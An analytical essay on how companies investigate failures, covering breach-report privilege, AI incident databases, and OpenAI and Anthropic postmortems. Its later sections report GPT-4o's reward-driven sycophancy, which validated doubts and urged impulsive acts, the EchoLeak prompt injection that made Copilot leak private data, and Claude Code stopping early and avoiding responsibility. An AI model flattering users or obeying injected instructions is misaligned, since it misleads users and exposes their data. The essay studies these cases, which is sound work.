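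In June 2020 the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in *In re: Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report on the breach. The report would have been protected from disclosure only if a lawsuit was a real likelihood when it was written, and if it would not have existed in essentially the same form without that prospect. Capital One easily met the first condition but failed the second. It had signed its first contract with Mandiant in 2015, and an agreement from January 2019 already promised the same services that its law firm, Debevoise, later ordered. The bank first paid for the work from a fund for "business critical" expenses, and then from its cybersecurity budget, relabelling those later payments as legal costs. The report went first to Debevoise, then to the board, the bank's regulators, its auditor and dozens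 of employees.

Capital One told the court that if it had hired Mandiant for business purposes, the investigation "would have focused on remediation", whereas its lawyers needed to know the causes because causes decide liability. This account of what the company would normally have ordered fits the suspicion that companies order shallow inquiries. The judge called the argument hollow because the earlier contract already covered the facts about causes. Capital One's account is also unreliable evidence of how companies investigate, because it was trying to keep the report out of court.

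Schwarcz and colleagues consider the ruling a turning point. None of the 23 lawyers they interviewed always encouraged a written final report, and about half routinely told the forensic firm not to write one. A forensic investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". One lawyer would order a full report if the attack had affected nobody, since nobody would then ask to see it. Several were least likely to want a report when the client's security had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely, so companies tend to get written reports on the failures they can learn least from.

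Lawyers were also wary of written recommendations. One gave the example of a forensic firm that suggests nine improvements, of which the client adopts three. If an attacker later gets in through a gap that one of the other six would have closed, the list becomes evidence of negligence. Interviewees described several such precautions, each of which had a legal reason but hindered the investigation.

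| What lawyers do | Legal reason | Cost to the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the forensic firm not to write a final report | An opponent can't obtain a document that doesn't exist. | Nobody can check progress a year later, and IT staff have nothing to show when they ask for money. |
| Keep recommendations oral | Courts may read written ones as business advice. | Details get lost. One investigator gave the example of a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block. |
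| Hire a firm that has never worked for the client | This makes a legal purpose more credible. | The newcomers have to learn the network in the middle of an emergency. |
| Route questions through the lawyer | This shows that the lawyer is directing the work. | Short-lived evidence can disappear during the delay. |
| Share findings only with a few decision makers | Wide distribution suggests a business purpose. | The employees who know the systems best leave the call once they have answered their questions. |

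Some of these precautions also have technical merits. A firm that used to guard the network may play down its own failure, so a new firm can be more honest. Early theories are often wrong. In one case, a chief executive blamed the attack on the IT director's infected computer until timestamps showed the attack had started earlier. Lawyers also said that forensic firms pad their reports with standard recommendations to sell more services, and many thought oral advice was enough. Forensic investigators said that lawyers often garbled the advice when they passed it on.

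A company may end up with a shallower investigation than its own interests would justify, because the lawyers and investigators it hires have their own businesses to protect. Most cyberattacks never lead to a lawsuit, but Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that law firms specializing in breaches, which get much of their work through insurers, overstate the risk of one because it keeps them in charge. Forensic firms depend on the same lawyers for their next case, and one investigator called the lawyer "the most important client".

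The interviews partly support the cost model. Lawyers discourage a written account when it might add to the claims over the first failure, as in the third row of the model's table. But some companies look for weaknesses despite the legal risk. Courts rarely protect security tests that a company runs before any attack, and most of the people interviewed thought companies ran them anyway because the benefit far outweighed the risk. A regulator's power also matters. A state insurance regulator who could threaten to revoke an insurer's licence usually got the information, while another regulator had almost stopped asking for reports because so few existed.

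Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They found many of their interviewees through insurers' lists of approved law firms, public rankings and recommendations, and they did not interview companies' in-house lawyers. They did not record the interviews, because people would have refused to take part, but they sent everyone a summary to correct. They did not compare how often companies with and without written reports suffered another attack, so their claim of harm to security rests on the judgement of experienced people, some of whom sell the reports.

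### One inquiry for the lawyers, another for the business

An obvious answer is a dual-track investigation, in which one team works privately for the lawyers and another finds out what the business needs to know. Sullivan & Cromwell's client memo *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) notes that the Capital One ruling mentions separate vendors, scopes of work or teams as ways to protect legal work. The memo suggests that a company consider hiring a second cybersecurity firm for its lawyers, or walling off a team within the first. The law firm Clark Hill lost a similar dispute in 2021, when a court found that it had really wanted advice on cybersecurity, not on law. Alston & Bird (2021) concluded from the case that companies should clearly separate an ordinary investigation of an incident from one for legal purposes.

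Nobody whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed endorsed the dual track as a way to protect confidentiality, and the lawyers considered it too expensive and unnecessary. The best-known example is the retailer Target, which persuaded a court to protect the lawyers' half of its investigation of a 2013 breach. But the payment card companies had required the other half, an independent inquiry.

A dual track also doesn't make the business inquiry thorough. Opponents in a lawsuit can usually obtain the business team's report, so the company has a reason to keep it bland and leave the hard questions to the lawyers' team. The judge in the Capital One case described the security staff's internal report on the breach as "relatively short and somewhat conclusory". Target's card investigation was different because someone outside the company was entitled to read it.

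### The case for privilege

Lawyers defend privilege by arguing that people speak more freely when their words can't end up in court. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* says that plaintiffs and regulators seize on candid remarks and take them out of context. An engineer who writes "we should have caught this months ago" may only be thinking aloud, but the sentence would look terrible to a jury. If engineers expect that, they will stop writing such sentences, and the next investigator will have less evidence.

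The interviews give this defence some support. One lawyer said that about three quarters of their cases had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that fewer than a quarter now did. If that is typical, weaker protection led to fewer written reports, not more openness. The pressure to avoid written reports has probably grown since then, because Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* (2025) reports that recent federal rulings have made breach documents harder to protect.

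But candour helps a company only if the people who could use it hear it. Under the present rules, a report is safest from disclosure when very few people have read it, so an engineer may speak frankly to a lawyer without the engineer's colleagues ever learning what was said. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the response to a cyberattack regardless of who runs it, and letting companies share their findings without losing that protection. In exchange, companies would have to disclose specified evidence about the attack, so that plaintiffs and regulators could still hold them to account. A court or legislature could see the appeal of this bargain without fully accepting the candour argument, but the bargain would depend on somebody checking that the evidence was complete.

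### What carries over to AI companies

An engineer who adds a line to a chatbot's prompt and closes the ticket is much like the nurse who borrowed linen. Both have helped the customer or patient and can feel pleased about it, but neither has told anyone who could remove the cause. However, a prompt edit reaches every customer at once and may prevent that particular error for good, while the linen can run out again the next day. A prompt edit can also leave a record, so a software company that keeps old versions of its prompts could count how many quick fixes led to further inquiry. In the hospitals, researchers needed 239 hours of observation to find this out.

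The hospital ranking of remedies does not transfer easily to AI. Hospitals retrain staff because it is cheap, while retraining a large AI model can be among the most expensive remedies its maker has. Adding an instruction to the system prompt is the closest equivalent to reminding a nurse of a policy. It may be just as weak, but engineers can test it on thousands of questions the same afternoon, which hospitals cannot do with a reminder to a nurse. Repeating Kellogg's count on AI postmortems would require a new scale, based on how well each kind of remedy had worked.

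Accident investigators often recommend changes that somebody else has to make and pay for. At an AI company, the investigators may be the engineers who must carry out the recommendations on top of their work on the next model, which gives them a stronger reason to stop at a cause they can fix quickly. But they also understand the system far better than an outsider and can often change it without asking anyone. Staff shortages at a rich company also differ from those at a Swedish rescue service, because the company has chosen how many people to assign.

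The findings on privilege probably carry over best to AI failures, since the American rules apply to documents about a chatbot as well as those about a hacker. After a data breach, an insurer's hotline may connect the breached company straight to a law firm, and an outside forensic firm can do most of the investigating. But if a model misbehaves because of its training, the people who trained it have to take part, so a lawyer would find it harder to keep the findings within a small group.

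The Capital One test also creates an awkward incentive for companies that routinely investigate incidents. Google's engineers write a postmortem after every incident of a certain kind, whether or not anyone might sue. A company with such a rule would struggle to persuade a court that it wrote a particular postmortem only because of a lawsuit, so its opponents could probably obtain the document. A cautious lawyer might then advise the company to keep writing postmortems but leave out anything that looks like negligence.

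## What incident databases can show about causes

Interviews can show that some investigators stop early, but not how often. To find that out, a researcher would want records of hundreds of failures, including what each company discovered and changed. There are several public collections of AI incidents, the largest with nearly 20,000 entries, but they record harm in much more detail than they record investigations.

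Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database in the hope of doing for AI what shared accident records had done for aviation. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, point out that the database depends on news reports, whereas specialist teams investigate air accidents and publish the details. They downloaded 962 incidents in March 2025. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 additions from May to July 2026, the last numbered 1618, although the numbering is not an exact count.

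The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find entries in articles from Event Registry, a news-collecting service. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, a hazard being an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The use of software makes it far larger than the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) database, which had hundreds of entries in 2025. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* adds classifications to incidents already in the AI Incident Database.

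| Collection | Who makes the entries | Fields on cause, investigation or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Editors, from news reports that anyone can submit | Technical causes for a few entries, and since 2023 a tag for reports containing a company's response |
| OECD monitor | Software, from news articles | Only what the machine-written summary happens to mention |
| AIAAIC | Editors, from news reports and public submissions | Public information only, without the logs or system details needed to find a root cause |
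| MIT tracker | MIT, from existing incidents | A broad causal class and a rating of confidence, but no field for investigation or remedy |

MIT's causal class is less useful for this purpose than its name suggests. It comes from a scheme that sorts risks by whether a person or an AI system caused them, on purpose or not, and before or after release. The false refund rule at the invented shop would count as an unintentional act of an AI system after release, as would almost any other chatbot error.

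Some labels in the AI Incident Database are more specific. The entry on Luda, a Korean chatbot that insulted minority groups, lists "distributional bias" as the cause. Ezell and colleagues, who cite this entry, note that with better information an investigator might learn, for instance, whether instructions to the human raters had biased the feedback used in training. Labels as specific as Luda's must be rare, because Richards and colleagues reported that no incident had one.

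### From a press report to a stated cause

An incident database can list a cause that nobody has investigated. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* opens with a summary, marked as AI-generated, that attributes several outages to code changes made with generative AI tools and to inadequate review of that code. A second machine-written passage explains why the event counts as an incident, but it omits the inadequate review, which was a human failing. It begins by calling the outages "directly linked" to AI systems and ends by describing harm "caused by AI system use and malfunction".

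The second passage reads like a finding about the cause, but its purpose is to show that the event belongs in the monitor, which only requires the software to establish that AI was involved and that harm followed. The other fields cover industries, affected groups, types of harm and the AI system's task. None of them records who established the cause, on what evidence, or whether the company agrees, and in this case Amazon disputes the stated cause. The OECD warns that the monitor's information does not represent its official views, but a researcher who counted causes across thousands of such entries would still have no way of spotting the dispute.

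Human editors are more careful. Most of the titles Atherton lists contain "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly". These words let readers know that a cause is unproven, which is useful, but they don't provide evidence for it.

### The evidence an investigator would need

In August 2025 Ezell and colleagues proposed recording more information about incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a browser or a bank account. Their framework separates three kinds of causal factor and links each to the evidence that could reveal it.

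| Kind of factor | What it covers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and the code connecting the model to its tools | System prompts, technical documentation and a log of changes between versions |
| Contextual factors | An unclear task, a broken or insecure tool, or false or malicious information | The user's prompts, whatever the agent read, and details of its tools |
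| Cognitive errors | Overlooking something, misunderstanding it, choosing badly, or carrying out the choice wrongly | Records of the agent's reasoning, its responses and its actions |

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but system and contextual factors produce them. "Cognitive error" here means a visible flaw in what an agent does and doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person. A model's written reasoning also needs careful interpretation, because it isn't always the reasoning that produced the answer.

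Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot leak private data without any action by the user. Public information shows that Copilot's safeguards failed to detect the instructions, but not whether the model misclassified them as the user's own or classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two errors would probably need different remedies. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but outsiders can't judge whether the fix matched the cause without the logs and a record of the changes.

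Developers and the companies that deploy their agents hold most of this evidence, and they don't have to give it to a voluntary database. They have good reasons to refuse, because the logs contain users' private information, the system details may be confidential, and companies are unsure what liability they would take on by sharing either. There is also no secure, standard channel for sending such material. Sometimes the evidence no longer exists by the time anyone asks for it. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored business customers' prompts and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing.

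Ezell and colleagues also think developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. That is closer to the commercial explanation, but a log missing from a database doesn't show whether the company withheld it to protect users or itself.

Even a complete record on this plan would leave out part of the dispute. Ezell and colleagues describe an aviation scheme with four levels of cause, the highest being the organization itself. Their own framework starts below that level, with training and design choices, and has no category for a hurried launch. They do want developers to keep their evaluation methods and results, so an investigator at the shop could at least find out that nobody had tested a refund question.

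### Few companies respond

The response tag was supposed to add some of the missing detail. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* calls for an account of what happened, why it happened, and what the company has done or will do to repair the damage and prevent a repeat. This is a reasonable outline for a postmortem, and companies can submit one directly.

Richards and colleagues examined the 163 reports that editors had tagged as responses, which covered 48 of the 962 incidents. Only five were official responses from a developer or deployer. The rest recorded the reactions of victims, legislators and others, or comments that a company made when a journalist or regulator asked. Those comments often blamed somebody else. For example, after a hospital found that an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for the developer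 said customers could tailor it to their own practice.

One of the five official responses came from Knightscope, whose security robot had collided with a 16-month-old boy at a Californian shopping centre in 2016. The company reported how far its robots had driven and how many sensors each one carried. The database's editors criticize the response for giving few details about how to prevent another collision. Richards and colleagues found the same weakness in the other official responses, which promised improvement without explaining what the company involved had learned. The lack of detail could reflect a narrow inquiry, or a thorough one followed by a cautious press statement.

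Microsoft's responses to different incidents give the cost model some support. When its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, the company published a blog post. When Microsoft harmed another organization in a different incident, it opened an inquiry within a month. The model would predict this difference, because an organization can usually make a failure more expensive for Microsoft than an individual user can. But the comparison rests on very few cases, and Richards and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

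They also report that companies which both built and ran the AI system account for 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a tagged response. That is 16 of 48 incidents, compared with about 22 if the share were 45%. Since most of the tags record other people's reactions, the gap shows very little about how companies investigate.

Public sources can support a much deeper analysis when officials have already investigated. Richards and colleagues cite Carl Macrae's 2022 study of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae drew on regulators' published reports to identify 24 sources of risk, including organizational and cultural ones.

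### Reports from ordinary software companies

The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) collects software companies' published accounts of their own outages, from social media posts to full postmortems. Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, counted 1,856 reports from 610 organizations in March 2022, and by the end of that year the VOID had almost 10,000. The VOID isn't specific to AI, but it has a field for the kind of analysis each report's writers used, which the AI collections lack.

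When Verica launched its incident database, the VOID, in 2021, it announced that only a quarter of the reports identified a root cause and fewer than 1% studied near misses. These figures do not necessarily mean that most inquiries stop early. Writers who agree with Richard Cook's objection to root causes may list several contributing factors instead, and some reports are two-line status-page notices that were not meant to explain the incident.

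Verica's view of root causes also seems to have changed. In 2021 it complained that only a quarter of reports "took the time" to find one. A year later it welcomed an apparent decline in root cause analysis and called the method shortsighted. The decline is doubtful, because Verica inferred it from the fact that root cause reports had not increased in proportion when it added four times as many incidents. Many of the added incidents seem to have come from status pages, which would lower the proportion even if no company had changed its methods.

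Nash's own objection is that the phrase "root cause" creates an artificial stopping point, which is close to Rasmussen's argument about stop rules.

Repair times are no better as a guide. Many companies track mean time to resolve, the average time from the start of an incident to its end. Nash (2022), in *Rethinking Reliability*, explains that most incidents are short but a few are extremely long, and these can dominate the average. One company's figures looked very bad because an update to its logs had taken 116 hours, although the company was not very worried about that delay.

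Nash used about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies to repeat a Google engineer's simulation, which artificially shortened half of the incidents and checked whether the average duration showed the improvement. About a third of the time, the average appeared to have got longer. She also found almost no correlation between how long incidents lasted and how severe they were. A company that closes its cases when the average duration recovers would therefore learn little about its reliability, let alone about causes.

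Some of the published reports do cover management decisions. In 2019 the software company GitLab described an outage it had narrowly avoided. Its engineers discovered that test certificates were in live use and that somebody had lost the key needed to replace them. They added that a year earlier the team had been four engineers and three newcomers still settling in. Nash labels that passage "Production pressures, limited people". GitLab had no angry customers to worry about, because the outage never happened.

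### Failures that never reach a database

News organizations tend to cover failures that are surprising or controversial, and the AI Incident Database's reports are almost all in English. Its contents also depend on what a few people choose to look for. Atherton noticed manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo, worked backwards through the local press and produced a large cluster of entries. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

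Scams, political influence campaigns and fake sexual images account for 64 of the 148 listed incidents. In most of these, somebody used a working product to do harm. The maker may have had safeguards to improve, but it had no broken service to restore, so these cases can't show whether restoring service cut short the search for a cause.

A collection of companies' own reports has a different bias. Nolan (2021), in *Gazing into the VOID*, observes that many of the most detailed public reports come from smaller organizations. Large AI companies may behave quite differently. Reports may also name a cause more confidently than the evidence allows. Allspaw (2020), in *Findings From The Field*, describes organizations whose engineers write incident reports for senior management, some of whom dislike reading that nobody knows what happened. A count of named causes would include such reports as successful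 diagnoses.

Some failures go unnoticed. If a shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she can't return her headphones, she may keep them, leaving nothing for a journalist or an engineer to report.

Press-based collections favour public scandals, in which companies have most reason to be guarded, so they may make narrow inquiries look more common than they are. The VOID leaves out every company that published nothing, which probably makes narrow inquiries look rarer than they are. There is no reason to expect these opposite biases to cancel out.

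### What a database would need to test the claim

These databases cannot show whether commercial pressure narrows investigations. Testing that would require measures of both the pressure on the company and the depth of its inquiry for each incident. None of the databases measures the pressure, and only the VOID has even a rough indication of depth.

| Extra field | What it would help to distinguish |
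|---|---|
| The dates on which service returned and the inquiry ended | An inquiry that continued after recovery from one that stopped with it |
| Who set the scope, and what they excluded | A narrow inquiry from a narrow public account |
| Each cause considered, and why investigators dropped it | A cause they disproved from one they thought too expensive to fix |
| Who would pay for a repeat | The cost model from theories based on workload or embarrassment |
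| Missing evidence, and the investigators' other duties | Commercial pressure from lost logs, privacy rules or a lack of staff |
| Which promised changes were in place a year later | A temporary stopgap from a remedy that never matched the cause |

Fewer than 200 incidents could be enough for the test. Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators name a management decision as a cause in 50% of cases where the company would pay for a repeat and 30% of cases where others would. A researcher would then need about 93 incidents of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

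Reading that many reports is practical. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) coded 189 reports from the VOID and found that people had to step in to resolve 75% of the incidents involving automation. Getting the extra fields filled in would be much harder. If companies could choose whether to take part, those with thorough investigations to show would probably volunteer first. So the sample would have to come from an authority that can demand answers, or from companies willing to give researchers all their incident records, including failures that never became public.

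## What OpenAI and Anthropic said about their own failures

No public database records which causes a company considered and dropped. The closest substitute is a long postmortem that the company chooses to publish. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, published several between April 2025 and April 2026. Three described incidents in which the product kept running but gave worse answers, and customers complained before the company had an explanation.

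### How thumbs-up data produced a flatterer

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday, April 25, 2025. Users immediately complained that it praised almost everything. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes one user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea had potential. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means seeking a user's approval at the expense of the truth. OpenAI acknowledged that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Tuesday the company had restored an earlier version.

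OpenAI published two explanations within about a week of releasing the update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised better training, more testing and a choice of personalities, but did not explain why it had released the update. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called this post "relatively thin" but compared the second, published on May 2, to a good postmortem of a service outage.

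In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In its second post, OpenAI explained that it combines several of these scores, which it calls reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

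An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal scores an honest answer at 0.9 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal counts for 30% of the total, the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.69. Another change, such as a better memory of the user, might add 0.1 to the flattering answer. On its own, that change also leaves the honest answer ahead, by 0.9 to 0.7. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.79 to 0.75. OpenAI likewise reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually. It didn't publish the weights, so outsiders can't repeat this calculation with the real figures.

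OpenAI also explained why it hadn't caught the problem. Its automated pre-launch evaluations generally looked good, but none measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the users' approval, and it decided to launch, which it later described as "the wrong call".

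OpenAI's account went beyond the thumbs signal, where a company trying to keep its account narrow could have stopped. OpenAI also said that people had approved the launch despite seeing a warning. It promised that such warnings could block future launches even when A/B results looked good, and that it would add sycophancy tests, offer volunteers an optional early trial and announce even small updates. The inquiry covered training and the launch decision, so the sign about scope, one of the four signs of a narrowed investigation, fits this case only in part. The inquiry also continued after the rollback.

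### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI relied on user approval both to train the April update and to judge whether the training had worked. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a test that counts them, so the A/B result was poor evidence that the training was safe. OpenAI came close to admitting this when it wrote that its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

But its remedies concern tests, launch rules and announcements. OpenAI did not say on May 2 whether it would keep the thumbs signal, give it less weight or drop it. In its first post, it had promised to revise how it used feedback and to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but the second post's list of process changes includes neither. The remedies address the launch error much better than they address the stated cause in training, which is the fourth sign. There are innocent explanations for this, since the company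 had been investigating for less than a week, it may regard its reward weights as trade secrets, and a thumbs-down often does mean that an answer was bad.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, asked who had authorized the release and what OpenAI knew beforehand about the risk. It pointed out that AI companies have an incentive to build products users enjoy, and that flattery is one way to do that. It cited the Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo, who told Fortune that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Three months after the rollback, OpenAI had published only general summaries of its repairs and had not arranged for independent verification.

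In November 2025, Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues reported in The New York Times on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The A/B test had compared several candidate versions of the update. Four employees said that users preferred the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. This return rate had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. OpenAI had listed "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests track, but had not said that the update did well on that measure.

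The interviews also conflict with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Both accounts could be true if the team used the channel for informal discussion and left the word out of its test results. If the employees are right, the warning was more specific than readers of OpenAI's statement would have thought. Argyris's theory predicts this kind of softening, in which staff know about an embarrassing cause and the official account describes it more vaguely.

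Even rolling back the April update did not fully remove the sycophancy. OpenAI told users that it had restored a version with "more balanced" behaviour, but that version, a March update known as GG, was also sycophantic. Chief executive Sam Altman publicly described "the last couple of" updates in similar terms. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company therefore stopped the rollback at a version it knew was flawed to preserve those gains. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three people who died, and by that November OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. These cases can't all be due to the April update, which was live for only a few days.

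In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model, and outside psychiatrists who compared the two found the new one better at detecting mental health problems. But in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on which of two answers people preferred. Versions trained this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, according to excerpts published by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. In a later memo, Altman asked for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*.

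The memos can't show what anyone was thinking in April. The return rates are stronger evidence because the people who approved the launch had them at the time. They suggest that a business measure helped get the update released, but not that it narrowed the investigation. The evidence for a narrowed investigation is that OpenAI explained how it had overruled its testers but not why it gave so much weight to returning users.

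### Three bugs at once

Anthropic's first long postmortem was about infrastructure, the machines and software that run a model after training. In August and early September 2025, Claude users reported bad answers with no obvious pattern. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traced them to three overlapping bugs.

| Bug | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouting, from August 5 | The service sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer conversations. | Corrected routing, from September 4 |
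| Corrupted output, from August 25 | A faulty setting on Google's TPU chips made very unlikely words probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. | Rollback on September 2, and a new test for unexpected characters |
| Faulty word selection, from late August | A fast, approximate search sometimes lost the most probable next word. | Rollbacks from September 4, then a switch to an exact search |

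The misrouting initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% two days later. A customer's follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

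An earlier workaround had hidden the third bug. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software then picks from the most likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software occasionally dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. The following August they fixed what they believed was the root cause, which was that different parts of the calculation stored numbers at different levels of precision, and removed the workaround. Without it, a deeper fault in the approximate search began to affect users.

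A fault went undiagnosed for eight months because the product still worked. Nothing in McAllister's account suggests that anyone ended the investigation early to save money. The engineers had found a real cause that explained the symptom, so they had reason to think they were finished, as Rasmussen's theory of stop rules would predict. For the final repair, Anthropic replaced the approximate search, which it had used because it was faster, and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

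Anthropic's evaluations missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because small effects are hard to detect. Suppose, using invented figures, that Claude normally answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, and that misrouting a question lowers its chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the score would drop by one or two answers, while chance alone typically moves it by about 13. At the 16% peak, the score would drop by about 32 answers. Somebody might notice that, but only if they ran the test on the live service at the time. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service.

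Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the answers people were complaining about. The complaints seemed contradictory because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints surged on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change. In this case, the technical explanation for the slow investigation is much stronger than the commercial one.

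Anthropic also kept investigating after the main repairs. On September 9, it announced in *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, that it had fixed two bugs and was still investigating. On September 12 it added another model to those affected, and on September 17 it closed the incident and published the postmortem. Each of the three bugs got a fix that addressed its cause. However, McAllister doesn't explain why Anthropic had not been running continuous quality tests on its live service, or whether anyone had asked for them and been passed over in favor of other work.

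Outsiders were mostly grateful. Willison welcomed the detail, though he thought Anthropic's reputation for reliability had suffered notably. The developer Tim Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, also appreciated the detail but considered it "the minimum level of transparency" and thought Anthropic owed customers more.

### Claude Code gets worse

In early March 2026, users of Claude Code began to complain that it had become careless and forgetful. On April 23, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributes the decline to three changes in the product. The underlying models had not changed.

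| Change | Stated reason | Effect | Why testing didn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, March 4 to April 7 | Long waits that made the program look frozen, and heavy token use | Users found Claude less intelligent. | Tests had shown a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted. |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions, March 26 to April 10 | Faster and cheaper resumption | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so Claude lost track of why it was doing things. | The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. |
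| A limit on the length of messages, April 16 to 20 | The new Opus 4.7 model was wordy. | One evaluation showed a 3% drop. | The evaluations before launch were too narrow. |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts. More reasoning usually improves results but takes longer and uses more tokens. Anthropic's own tests had shown that the medium setting made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster. So the first cause was a deliberate product decision, which the company later called "the wrong tradeoff". This is evidence against the idea that companies blame only odd bugs for their failures.

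The second change involved a cache, which stores a conversation temporarily so that the service doesn't have to process all of it again at every message. The cache no longer held the conversation once a user had been away for an hour, so Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once, leaving less to process when the user came back. A bug made the software keep deleting reasoning for the rest of the session. Anthropic believes this also made the cache useless for later messages and used up customers' allowances faster.

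Several reviews, automated tests and trials by staff failed to catch this bug. Afterwards Anthropic had its models review the faulty code again. Given enough of the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.7 came out only on April 16, which suggests that the automated review available before then would have missed the bug.

The third change told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and 100 in most final answers. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After repairing the first two faults, Anthropic kept investigating and found a 3% drop by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations. A drop that small is easy to miss. If it means a fall from 80% to 77% of questions right, a tester needs roughly 2,900 questions per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. Anthropic might not have found the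 third cause if it had stopped investigating once the caching bug was fixed. But it had shipped the third change, alongside a new model, while it was already investigating falling quality.

Anthropic promised to run broad evaluations for every change to the system prompt, to release risky changes gradually, and to have more of its staff use the same version as customers. These remedies fit the stated causes well. In September 2025, however, the company had already promised more sensitive evaluations and better ways to follow up users' complaints. Six months later, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce what users were describing. But this time the company could immediately rule out the systems that run the model, where the 2025 bugs had been. The earlier repairs may have worked for those systems without covering the product built on top of them.

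### The Laurenzo audit and the first replies

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. In early April she used GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults, to publish an analysis of her own records. It covered 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening a file). She found that Claude, which used to research before editing, now often edited straight away. According to Claw Times, which cites The Register, Claude went from reading code an average of 6.6 times before each edit to 2. Its attempts to stop early, avoid responsibility or ask for needless permission rose from none before March 8 to about ten a day by the end of the month.

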